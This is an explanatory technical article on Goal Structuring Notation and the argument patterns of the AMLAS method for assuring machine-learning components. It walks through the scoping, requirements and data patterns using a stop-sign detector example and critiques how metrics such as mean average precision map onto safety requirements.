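# Goal Structuring Notation argument patterns in AMLAS and how they are instantiated

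## Safety cases, Goal Structuring Notation and argument patterns

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for arguing that a machine-learning component, such as the part of a self-driving car that recognises road signs, is safe enough to use. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021 and a revised version in 2025. A developer who follows it produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. AMLAS supplies the outline of that argument as diagrams with blanks, which the developer fills in with the details of a particular component. The diagrams are in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way to draw an argument as claims, reasoning steps and evidence.

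### Why machine learning needs its own safety case

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards and regulations call for safety cases. A safety case presents an argument that breaks one overall claim into smaller claims and supports these with particular pieces of evidence. Test reports, inspection records and analyses are not enough on their own, because the regulator would have to guess how each one relates to safety. The argument holds only within its stated context, so a case for a car on dry motorways gives no reason to trust the same car on icy lanes.

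Engineers who write ordinary software begin from a specification, a document that sets out what the program must do, and later check the code against it. Developers of a machine-learning model have no such document for the behaviour that matters most. In supervised learning they collect a training set of n examples,

T = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)

where each xᵢ is an input, such as an image, and each yᵢ is the correct answer, or label, which a person has usually supplied by hand. They assume that some unknown function f produced the labels, so that y = f(x), and they search for a function h that comes close to f. To do this they adjust the numbers inside h so as to shrink a loss function, which measures how far h is from f. Nobody ever writes f down.

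The developers want an h that also works on inputs outside T, but they cannot check all of those inputs. One high-definition colour video frame contains over six million numbers, and a camera on a public road will meet rain, glare and damaged signs in too many combinations to test. The examples therefore play the role that a specification plays in ordinary software, and the safety argument has to cover them. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a component that identifies medical conditions in scans from UK hospitals. The aim of working on inputs outside T becomes a requirement that the developers gather scans from all four models of MRI machine used in those hospitals. The matching evidence is a training set that contains scans from all four.

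Paterson and colleagues take their method's starting requirements from conventional hazard analysis and leave system-level testing to existing practice. They add the middle of the argument, about data, labels and training, for which older safety cases had no place. They therefore somewhat overstate the break when they hold that the established methods for assuring software do not apply to machine-learning components.

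### The elements of the notation

The reference for GSN is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), now in its third version. It contains a small worked argument about a fictional industrial press that can introduce nearly every GSN element.

The argument starts from a claim, or goal, which engineers draw as a rectangle and label with a G and a number. Here G1 is "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant". Three context elements (C) beside it clarify the claim by pointing to descriptions of the press design, its operation and the plant. The phrase "acceptably safe" deliberately has no context element, because the argument underneath G1 gives it its meaning.

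Two strategies (S), drawn as parallelograms, sit below G1. A strategy is the reasoning step that breaks a claim into smaller claims. S1 covers every identified operating hazard, and S2 covers compliance with every applicable standard and regulation. Each strategy has its own context, a list of hazards for S1 and a list of standards for S2, and each item on the list leads to one claim. The list for S1 has three hazards: the plunger could trap the operator's hands, the drive machinery could trap the operator's hands, and the drive machinery could trap the operator's upper body. The list for S2 has three documents.

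In the branch about hands in the drive machinery, the claim that the design sufficiently mitigates this hazard rests on two further claims. The first is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. A claim that the design provides adequate protection supports it, and a solution (Sn), drawn as a circle, supports that claim in turn. A solution is a reference to evidence, in this case an inspection report. The second claim is that the press halts safely if someone tampers with the cage. It has no support yet, so a hollow diamond under its box marks it as undeveloped.

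The two remaining elements are drawn as ovals and do not appear in the press example. An assumption (A) states something that the author takes as true without supporting it. S1 could have the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified", which appears elsewhere in the standard. A justification (J) gives the reason for a choice, for instance that a safety standard permits the author's line of argument.

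Two kinds of arrow join the elements. A solid-headed arrow means support, and a hollow-headed one attaches a context, assumption or justification. An author who draws support arrows from a goal to several smaller goals asserts that the smaller goals, if all true, are enough to establish the larger one. Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath the element they are attached to, while a justification applies only to that element. Loops are not allowed, because a claim in a loop would support itself.

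Writing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram of the press, for example, would look the same if the inspector had examined a different machine. The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes GSN as a way to document an argument that its author asserts, and leaves readers to judge whether the support is adequate.

### Argument patterns

Researchers at York devised GSN in the early 1990s in the ASAM-II project, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments and on methods for stating engineering requirements as goals. Tim Kelly, then a researcher at York, developed a step-by-step method for building GSN diagrams from the top claim down. In *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* (1997), Kelly and his colleague John McDermid proposed that engineers record recurring argument structures for reuse as "safety case patterns".

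Engineers were already reusing arguments, mostly by copying text from one project's safety case into the next. Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Patterns*, identify three problems with this: an assumption that held for the old system might fail for the new one, nobody could trace where a faulty argument had spread, and companies had no medium for recording what their experienced staff knew about arguing well. To address these problems, they borrowed the idea of patterns from software engineers, who had adapted it to program design from the work of the architect Christopher Alexander. Alexander had tried to write down what makes a courtyard or a street pleasant to use, so that others could repeat it. Like the software engineers, Kelly and McDermid attached a written description to every pattern, covering its intent, its pitfalls and the situations it suits. For safety, they considered it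 even more important to record where a pattern does not belong. They wanted patterns to provide themes and building blocks that engineers could adapt to each case, rather than complete safety cases or fixed rules.

A pattern is a reusable argument structure with the application-specific parts left blank. In a small example from Kelly and McDermid, the top claim is "{System X} is Safe". The curly brackets enclose a placeholder that the developer must replace with specific content. A small triangle under the claim's box marks the claim as uninstantiated, meaning that its wording is still incomplete. A developer working on the press would write "The press is safe" and delete the triangle.

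The strategy under this claim is to argue that each safety-related function of the system is safe, and a context element refers to the list of those n functions. The next claim is "{Function Y} is safe". The line leading to it has a solid ball labelled n, the symbol for multiplicity, which means the developer must repeat the branch once for each function. If an analysis of the press finds three safety-related functions, the finished diagram has three such claims, each naming a different function. The claim in the pattern has both the triangle and the hollow diamond because the developer must first fill in the function's name and then support the claim.

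The pattern also contains a choice. Functions that are safe individually can still interfere with each other, so the developer must argue either that they are wholly independent or that their interactions create no hazard. A solid diamond where the line forks marks a choice, and a label such as "1 of 2" gives the number of branches to select. A hollow ball marks the single branch below it as optional. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), people confused the two in earlier versions.

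Instantiating a pattern means filling its placeholders, repeating or selecting branches, and developing the unfinished claims. Replacing {System X} with the name of a press is clerical work, but deciding whether the press's functions are independent takes engineering analysis. The standard requires authors to remove every pattern symbol from a finished safety case, unless the argument is highly repetitive, in which case they may publish the pattern with a table of all the values that go into it. An undeveloped claim can remain in a finished diagram, where it is visible as a gap in the argument.

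If the list of functions omits one, the finished argument lacks a branch but still looks complete. An author can address doubts of this kind with an assurance claim point (ACP), a black square with an identifier that refers the reader to a separate argument for having confidence in that part of the diagram. If the square is on the solution that cites the press inspection report, the separate argument would give reasons to trust the report, such as the inspector's competence. It would instead give reasons to think the report is enough to support the claim above it if the square is on the arrow between the two. In AMLAS, ACPs connect the arguments about data and training to the main argument.

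Version 3 of the standard added the assurance claim point, along with symbols for challenging an argument. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, reasoning step or piece of evidence. A reviewer can draw it as a further goal or solution with a dashed arrow to its target, and a cross over the target shows that the challenge succeeded. Version 3 also has a shaded triangle for an argument that continues on another diagram, and an "away goal", which repeats a claim supported in a separate part of the safety case.

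### AMLAS in outline

The patterns in AMLAS grew out of 2020 work by Picardi and colleagues, most of whom later wrote the AMLAS guidance. Their main pattern has a single claim, that the model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context. The operating environment, the requirements, the model, the development data and the test data are the context for this claim, and the verification results are the solution. The pattern has six assurance claim points, and the confidence arguments behind them all use one generic pattern, in which the developer lists the qualities an item should have and shows which activities secured each one. Data, for example, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A five-stage development process generates the evidence.

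*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages, each with its own argument pattern. The stages are divided into 17 numbered activities, and the last activity in each stage is to instantiate that stage's pattern. Every artefact, meaning any document, data set, model or result that a developer uses or produces, has a letter in square brackets. In the first stage, for instance, [B] is the description of the operating environment, [F] is the blank pattern and [G] is the completed argument. Readers can use the letters to trace a placeholder in a diagram to the artefact that fills it.

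| Stage | What the developer does | Activities (2021) | Completed argument (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Identifies which system safety requirements fall on the component, and in what setting | 1–2 | [G] |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates those requirements into measurable properties of the model and validates the translation | 3–5 | [K] |
| 3. Data management | Specifies, gathers and validates the data | 6–9 | [T] |
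| 4. Model learning | Trains the model and tests it internally | 10–12 | [Y] |
| 5. Model verification | Checks the model independently of its development | 13–14 | [CC] |
| 6. Model deployment | Integrates the model into the system and tests the result | 15–17 | [HH] |

The developer works through the stages iteratively. If verification reveals conditions in which the model fails to meet a requirement, the developer may have to collect more data, retrain the model or reconsider the requirement.

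Paterson and colleagues published the second version of AMLAS in the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* in 2025. It keeps the six stages but changes the patterns for verification and deployment. It also adds an activity to the deployment stage, bringing the total to 18, and the artefact labels now run to [JJ]. As a result, some labels refer to different artefacts in the two versions. For example, [HH] is the completed deployment argument in the 2021 guidance but the set of integration test results in the 2025 paper.

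Both versions cover only a machine-learning component, not the whole system around it. The component consists of the model (the trained function) and the hardware and software that run it. The system's safety requirements, including the acceptable level of risk, have to come from outside AMLAS. Both versions are aimed mainly at offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before it goes into use. Paterson and colleagues add that they have in mind conventional models, such as image classifiers, and not large language models. However, the published uses listed on the University of York's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page include the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis using reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. AMLAS did not fit reinforcement learning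 closely, so Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) developed a separate variant, AMLAS-RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a stop-sign detector in a self-driving car. Software evens out the light in each frame from the car's video camera, removes noise and resizes the frame. The object detector, which is the machine-learning component, then draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object and labels the contents, for example as "car" or a type of traffic sign. The results go into a database that tracks the objects around the car, and a decision component uses the database to control the brakes, accelerator and steering. The detector can fail at locating objects or at labelling them. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it puts a real sign in the wrong place, the car may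 brake abruptly on a motorway for a sign that applies only to vehicles taking the exit. It may also box a stop sign correctly but label it "give way". The likelihood and severity of each failure depend on the car and the roads it uses.

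## The scoping and safety requirements patterns

The first two AMLAS patterns connect the safety of a whole system to quantities that developers can measure on a trained model. Their claims and strategies are numbered the same way in the 2021 guidance and the 2025 paper.

### The scoping pattern

The top claim of the Stage 1 pattern, G1.1, is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". Allocated requirements are system safety requirements that engineers have assigned to the ML component and worded without reference to machine learning. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues fill the placeholder with "The object detection component". Four context elements define the other terms in the claim, and each refers to an artefact.

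| Context | Artefact | Content for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| C1.1 | [B], description of the operating environment | The roads, weather and light in which the car will drive |
| C1.2 | [C], description of the system and its architecture | A document such as "System and architecture report 2.04", covering the camera, object database and decision component |
| C1.3 | [D], description of the ML component | The detector's task, with video frames as input and labelled boxes as output |
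| C1.4 | [E], allocated safety requirements | SR1, SR2 and SR3, set out below |

The content of [B] and [C] affects how demanding [E] has to be. Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers may allocate a weaker requirement to the model if a component without machine learning can do part of the same work. In the car, a map with the position of every stop sign could be such a component. A human supervisor can also do part of the work, but engineers then have to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

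Assumption A1.1 is that the system safety process has identified the requirements allocated to the component. The developer of the detector assumes this, and the justification for it belongs in the safety case for the whole car. If the analysts overlooked temporary stop signs at roadworks, for example, every later stage could succeed without anyone testing the detector on them.

Paterson and colleagues consider an open road environment particularly difficult to describe completely. They suggest that developers may need a confidence argument for each of the four contexts, but they leave these arguments off the diagram to keep it clear. A developer who copies the diagram could therefore omit them and still have a diagram that looks complete.

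Strategy S1.1 divides the support for G1.1 into arguments about development and deployment. The development argument continues in the Stage 2 pattern, and the deployment argument continues in the Stage 6 pattern.

### The detector's allocated requirements

Paterson and colleagues begin with a requirement that the car obey all traffic signs, and narrow it to stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then use the number of stop signs the car is expected to meet in 1,000 miles to get the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so they use the frame rate and the decision component's rules to work out how many frames the detector must find the sign in. The car's top speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away detection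 has to begin.

The paper gives no figures for these steps, only the resulting requirements:

- **SR1:** when a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, the detector must find it, in the right place, in 95% of frames.
- **SR2:** in any one frame, the chance of reporting a stop sign on the planned route that does not exist must be below 1%.
- **SR3:** the detected position of a stop sign must be within 1.2 metres of its true position.

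SR2 is included because a car that brakes for no reason may cause a rear-end collision or lead other drivers to overtake suddenly. SR3 is included because a sign in the wrong position may appear to apply to the wrong road.

SR1 has two possible readings. A car travelling at a steady 15 metres per second with a 30-frame-per-second camera collects 160 frames over the last 80 metres. If the 95% applies to each sign separately, the detector can miss any given sign in up to eight of those frames and still meet SR1, which is probably harmless. If it applies to all frames pooled together, the detector could meet SR1 while missing 50 of every 1,000 signs in every frame, and the car would drive through those 50 junctions.

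Whether SR2 is safe depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames per second, a rate just under 1% allows about 18 false detections a minute, which is tolerable only if the decision component ignores isolated ones. Ignoring isolated detections would not help with an advertising board that looks like a stop sign for several seconds. SR3 has no percentage, so on a strict reading a single misplaced sign violates it.

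### The safety requirements pattern

Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend and the explicit requirements that engineers build and test against. A driving instructor can tell a learner to watch for stop signs and rely on the learner to know what counts as one, but developers of a model have to turn the same intention into numbers. They generally cannot measure risk on a model directly, so they measure something related, such as the number of correct detections on a test set. Errors that count equally in such a measure can have very different effects, as when a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than one that reads it as 30 mph.

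The top claim of the Stage 2 pattern, G2.1, is that the development of the model satisfies the allocated safety requirements. Strategy S2.1 supports this claim through ML safety requirements, which translate the allocated requirements into measurable properties of the model. They form artefact [H] and appear as context C2.1. In justification J2.1, the developer explains the translation and names any allocated requirement it does not fully cover. For example, a requirement for a fast response depends on the hardware as well as the model, so the developer cannot verify it on the model alone.

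Two claims support S2.1. The validity claim, G2.3, is that this translation preserves the intent of the allocated requirements. Its evidence is the validation results, [J], and justification J2.2 gives the reasons for the chosen validation method. The satisfaction claim, G2.2, is that the model satisfies the ML safety requirements. Its contexts are the model [V] and the data sets [N], [O] and [P], and assurance claim points link these to the arguments about training and data.

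G2.1 depends on both claims. If G2.3 is false, a model can pass every test in the safety case and still be unsafe, because the tests measure the wrong thing.

Strategy S2.2 then divides G2.2 by type of requirement. G2.4 covers performance, meaning quantitative measures such as accuracy. G2.5 covers robustness, meaning that the model still performs well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. The developer repeats the branch under each claim once per requirement and uses the verification pattern to show that the model meets it. The 2021 guidance also allows other types of requirement beneath S2.2, such as interpretability, where they affect safety.

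Paterson and colleagues fill G2.4 and G2.5 with one requirement each:

- **MLR1:** the detector's mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90.
- **MLR2:** MLR1 must hold over a table of weather, lighting and other conditions.

They chose mean average precision because it combines recall, precision and localisation accuracy, which correspond roughly to SR1, SR2 and SR3. This choice fits poorly with their own advice that a single value can rarely define a safe threshold. Hawkins and colleagues had already warned that systems developed against one measure may pass their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements among their open questions. Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton (2025), in *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, likewise count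 specifying traceable requirements among the field's most significant challenges.

### Average precision and the three requirements

An object detector gives every box a confidence score, and the car acts only on boxes whose score is above some threshold. To grade the boxes, testers compare each one with the box that a person drew. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover:

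IoU = area(predicted ∩ true) / area(predicted ∪ true)

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch. A prediction is a true positive (TP) if its IoU with a real sign exceeds a set limit, often 0.5, and otherwise a false positive (FP). A real sign without a matching prediction is a false negative (FN). Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. A lower confidence threshold lets more boxes through, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision p against recall r as the threshold varies:

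AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that mean average precision is the average of AP over all object classes, and that some testers also average over several IoU limits. Detecting only stop signs involves one class. Paterson and colleagues do not state an IoU limit for MLR1.

The counterexamples that follow are original calculations from these definitions and do not come from Paterson and colleagues. Take a test set of 1,000 frames, each with one stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres. A detector finds the sign in 900 frames, draws the boxes perfectly and makes no false detections. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, and it has no detections beyond that point, so

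AP = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

The detector satisfies MLR1 but violates SR1, because it finds the sign in 90% of frames instead of the required 95%. This result does not depend on how testers approximate the area under the precision-recall curve. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) describes a method that averages the precision at eleven recall levels from 0 to 1, and by this method the detector scores 10/11, or about 0.91.

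A threshold of 0.95 in MLR1 would partly fix this. Precision is never above 1, so AP can't exceed the highest recall the detector reaches, and a detector with an AP of 0.95 must find at least 95% of the signs at some confidence threshold. But that confidence threshold may let through many false detections. If precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0.5 from there to full recall, the AP is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. To reach 95% recall, the car then has to accept 950 false boxes along with 950 true ones. That is almost one false box per frame, while SR2 limits false detections to under 1% of frames.

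Average precision is a poor match for SR2 in another way. SR2 is a rate per frame, and most frames on a real road contain no stop sign, but precision depends on how many of these empty frames the test set includes. Suppose a detector finds 900 signs and reports a false one in 1% of empty frames. Its precision is 0.90 if the test set includes 10,000 empty frames, and about 0.47 if it includes 100,000. Testers cannot use the usual false positive rate, because there is no natural count of the places where a detector correctly reports nothing. They instead use the average number of false positives per image, as *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes, and this is close to the quantity in SR2.

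MLR1 is furthest from SR3. Paterson and colleagues do not say how the car converts a box into a position, but one simple method is to infer distance from apparent size. An object that looks half as tall is twice as far away. Suppose a sign is 80 metres away and the detector draws a box inside the true one, with the same proportions and half the area. The IoU is 0.5. Each side is 1/√2 of its true length, so the inferred distance is 80 × √2 ≈ 113 metres. The error is about 33 metres, while the limit is 1.2 metres.

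Stricter forms of the metric reduce the error without removing it. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, describe the version from the COCO image collection, which averages AP over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95. A detector that finds every sign with an IoU just above 0.90 passes nine of the ten limits and scores 0.90. At 80 metres, its boxes could still give a distance error of about 4.3 metres. Keeping the error within 1.2 metres at that range would require an IoU of about 0.97. For a sign 0.75 metres across, seen by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the detector would have to measure the width of a nine-pixel box to about a seventh of a pixel. The car would almost certainly need another source of distance, such as a laser scanner or a map, and the engineers would then have to allocate part of SR3 to that source.

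Oksuz and colleagues illustrate the general problem using three detectors that have the same AP but quite different faults. AP does not change with the quality of the boxes once they are above the IoU threshold.

IoU also treats boxes that are too large and too small alike, even when only one kind is dangerous. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) compares two boxes around a pedestrian. One has an IoU above 0.5 but leaves part of the person outside, so a car that treats the uncovered area as free road could hit them. The other is so large that its IoU is below 0.5, yet a car that stays out of the box will never touch the pedestrian. *USC* (2022) therefore makes full coverage of the object the safety requirement, so that the car never overestimates its distance. This works for obstacles but would not be enough for stop signs.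 A sign that appears too close may seem to belong to a different junction, so SR3 has to limit errors in both directions.

*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes building safety into the score itself, using a recall that gives more weight to more dangerous objects and a "critical average precision" based on that recall. Such weights could make the score depend mostly on nearby signs on the planned path. The result would still be a single number, in which high precision can make up for low recall.

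### The direction of the proposed justification

Paterson and colleagues recognise that the choice of 0.90 needs a justification showing that the detector satisfies all three allocated requirements. They propose calculating distances from the images in the development data and showing "that an IOU that violates the mAP also violates the distance requirement SR3".

This is the wrong way round. The proposal would establish

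not MLR1 ⇒ not SR3

which is equivalent to SR3 ⇒ MLR1. G2.3 needs the converse, MLR1 ⇒ SR3. In other words, every detector that violates SR3 must also violate MLR1, so that the test catches it. (The wording also mixes two levels, since an IoU describes one box and mean average precision describes a whole test set.)

The proposed demonstration would show that MLR1 is no stricter than it needs to be. Such a demonstration is easier to give for a lax requirement than for a demanding one. If the developers required an IoU of only 0.1, for example, a nested box below that limit would place a sign that is 80 metres away at more than 250 metres. This clearly violates SR3, so the demonstration would succeed for such boxes. Yet a nested box with an IoU of 0.2 would pass the requirement and place the same sign at about 179 metres.

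The implication does not always hold even in the paper's direction. If a sign is 0.75 metres wide and the detector draws a box of the right size one full width too far to the left, the IoU is zero, but the position is wrong by only 0.75 metres, which is within the limit. An IoU threshold therefore cannot substitute for SR3 without further assumptions about the kinds of error the detector makes.

### Robustness and the table of conditions

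MLR2 has the same weaknesses, because it repeats MLR1 under different conditions. The table it relies on lists six features. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high, and glare has four settings. Ambient light may be normal, bright or dark. The sign may be fully visible, 10% hidden or 50% hidden, and its damage may be absent, minor or severe. This gives 21 settings and 1,728 combinations, some of which cannot occur.

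MLR2 does not specify whether the score must reach 0.90 in each setting, in each combination of settings or only on average. If 5% of the test images have heavy fog, and the detector finds no signs in those images but every sign in the rest, with no false detections, its AP over the whole set is 0.95. It would meet the requirement on average but fail it in heavy fog. Paterson and colleagues describe checking MLR1 as each feature varies, which would expose this failure but could miss one that occurs only when fog and darkness are combined.

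In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues argue that developers should not separate performance from robustness. Hawkins, who led the 2021 guidance, is a co-author. The team writes each requirement as a performance target and a bounded set of conditions in which the target must be met. To identify the conditions for a car's camera, they sort 22 causes of degraded images, such as scratches on the lens and distortion by the windscreen, into five groups and list the feasible combinations within each group.

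The five lists have 252 rows, each of which yields a requirement. Combining the lists would give about 80 million rows, so developers would have to choose which ones matter, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave that to future work. Their position paper does not test the format on a real detector. The format would still remove the ambiguity in MLR2, because each claim under G2.5 would include both a number and the exact conditions in which it applies.

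### What a sound validity argument would contain

A developer could support G2.3 by giving each allocated requirement its own ML safety requirement and measuring all of them at the confidence threshold the car will use.

| Allocated requirement | Matching requirement on the model | What the developer still has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Recall of at least 95% on frames with a stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres, plus a limit on the share of signs missed in most of their frames | That the car can stop in time, given the decision component's rules |
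| SR2 | False stop signs in fewer than 1% of frames, including frames with no sign | That the test drives include enough misleading objects |
| SR3 | Position error of at most 1.2 metres, measured in metres against known sign positions | How the car calculates position, and which component supplies the distance |

Paterson and colleagues compare trained models directly on SR1 and SR2 when choosing between them, so developers evidently do not need average precision to test either one.

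*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) sets separate requirements in a full AMLAS safety case for a simulated emergency brake that detects pedestrians. The component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, may produce false positives at a rate of at most 0.1% per image within 80 metres, and must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position. To limit runs of errors, another requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the component must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image.

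The numbers in such requirements also need a derivation. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works one out for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign at an airport. The safety analysis allows a probability of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation that the component fails to confirm a sign. The component looks at 12 images and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least six, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, then

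P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The probability of failure reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, which means a recall of at least 0.9 in testing. This is the calculation that Paterson and colleagues describe in words for SR1 but do not carry out. It covers only missed signs, and Pai accepts that leaving out false detections makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

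Successive images of the same sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Pai defends the independence assumption on the grounds that it serves only to set the requirements, which testers must check on real image sequences. This defence is only partly convincing. Suppose a detector misses one sign in ten in all 12 images, perhaps because those signs are dirty, and finds the others every time. Its recall is 0.9, as required, but it fails to confirm 10% of signs, 500 times the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai keeps that limit as a requirement on the whole component, and a test against it would reveal the problem, but a validity argument that relied on recall alone would be unsound.

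*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) offers a more general way to connect the two levels. It criticises earlier safety case patterns, including that of Picardi and colleagues, for giving no details of how to refine system requirements into component requirements. The same criticism applies to G2.3, where the validation results sit under the claim with no reasoning in between.

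Their own template starts from a limit on the probability that a perception error leads to a crash. The developer divides this limit among pairs, each made up of a driving scenario and a sequence of errors that would be dangerous in it. For the stop-sign detector, one pair would be a car approaching a junction and a run of missed frames long enough to delay braking. For each pair, the developer sets limits on how often the scenario arises, how often the errors occur and how often a crash follows. Further steps lead to error rates for single frames, which testers can measure. The method makes every link explicit, but developers need good estimates of how often each scenario occurs on real roads.

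Logic can help check that the links hold. Cheng and colleagues translated a small GSN argument about pedestrian detection into formulas and gave them to a theorem prover. The goal was that boxes enlarged by a fixed amount would always cover the pedestrian in operation. The supporting claims were that the training data faithfully represent the operating conditions and that the enlarged boxes cover every label in those data. The goal did not follow from these claims, even with an extremely strong version of the claim about the data. They had to add the assumptions that each label contains the whole pedestrian, and that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. A similar exercise with MLR1 and SR3 would have exposed the reversed implication.

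AMLAS lets developers choose how to produce the validation results [J] and suggests expert review or simulation. Borg and colleagues used a formal inspection, in which reviewers from the partner organisations read the requirements individually, met to compare their findings and later checked the corrections. The inspection led to two new requirements, which require the component to identify pedestrians regardless of their size and appearance in the image. Reviewers can find such omissions, but they may not notice that a component could satisfy a familiar metric without meeting the requirement the metric replaces.

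To validate the ML safety requirements by simulation, developers simulate a system that meets them and observe what happens. Many different detectors could meet the requirements, and the outcome depends on which ones are simulated. A detector that misses the stop sign in a random tenth of frames would probably let the car stop every time. One that misses every tenth sign in all frames would let the car drive through some junctions without stopping. If neither makes false detections, both have an average precision of 0.90, so a simulation supports G2.3 only if it includes the most dangerous detectors that still meet the requirements.

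## The data and model learning patterns

Claim G2.2, that the stop-sign detector satisfies its ML safety requirements, refers to a model and three data sets. Good test scores are weak evidence for this claim if the data were poor, or if the developers kept adjusting the model until it happened to pass. The Stage 3 pattern therefore provides an argument that the data are good enough, and the Stage 4 pattern provides an argument that the developers built the model properly. Both connect to G2.2 at assurance claim points.

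### The data pattern

Developers use the development data [N] to train the model and adjust the training settings. They use the internal test data [O] to assess models they are considering for release. The verification data [P] stay hidden from the developers until they have chosen a model, and other people then use these data to look for failures.

The top claim, G3.1, is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. The three data sets are its context. Strategy S3.1 supports it through the data requirements, [L], which describe the data that the team needs, and two claims follow:

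- **G3.2:** the data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements. The evidence is a justification report, [M], based on expert review or statistical analysis.
- **G3.3:** the data meet the data requirements. The context is the data generation log, [Q], in which the team records how it collected, processed and supplemented the data.

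Strategy S3.2 divides G3.3 into four claims, one for each type of data requirement, and justification J3.1 gives the reasons for using these types. G3.4 covers relevance, G3.5 completeness, G3.6 accuracy and G3.7 balance. Each has its own validation results, [S], as evidence. (The 2025 diagram misprints G3.2, G3.3 and J3.1 as G2.2, G2.3 and J2.2, which are labels from the Stage 2 pattern.)

The four criteria come from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. Data are relevant if they match the setting in which the system will operate, and accurate if measurements and labels are correct. Completeness is how well the data cover real-world conditions, while balance concerns the proportions within the data set. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from male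 patients.

G3.2 is a modest claim because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, no data set can guarantee that a model will satisfy its requirements. But its wording allows a circular argument. A developer whose model already passes its tests could cite that model as proof that developing one was possible, even though the data argument is meant to give confidence in those tests. G3.2 also covers only the development of a model, not whether the data requirements lead to test data that would expose a bad one.

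### Data requirements for the stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues give five data requirements for the detector, with an example of the evidence for each.

| Requirement | Criterion | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Relevance | Images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera | A different camera took the images, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
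| DR2 | Relevance | All road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team must remove those with irrelevant signs |
| DR3 | Accuracy | Each bounding box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Labelling staff received training, and the team checked a random sample of boxes |
| DR4 | Balance | There are equal numbers of samples for each road sign in the Highway Code | The team merged rare wildlife warning signs into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
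| DR5 | Completeness | There are samples for each viable combination in the table of conditions | The team found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

The evidence for DR1 is weak because two cameras with the same resolution can differ in lens distortion, colour and mounting height, and the word "sufficiently" sets no limit on the difference. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the safety case for a simulated pedestrian braking system, has separate requirements for image format and camera position.

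For DR2, the German images are close to the survey's example of irrelevant data, a set of only German road signs for a system meant for UK roads. Removing images with German-only signs would satisfy the requirement as worded, but it would not add signs that exist only in Britain. Most signs in the remaining images would also still be on the right-hand side of the road, because Germans drive on the right. The team would need a further requirement on where signs stand relative to the car.

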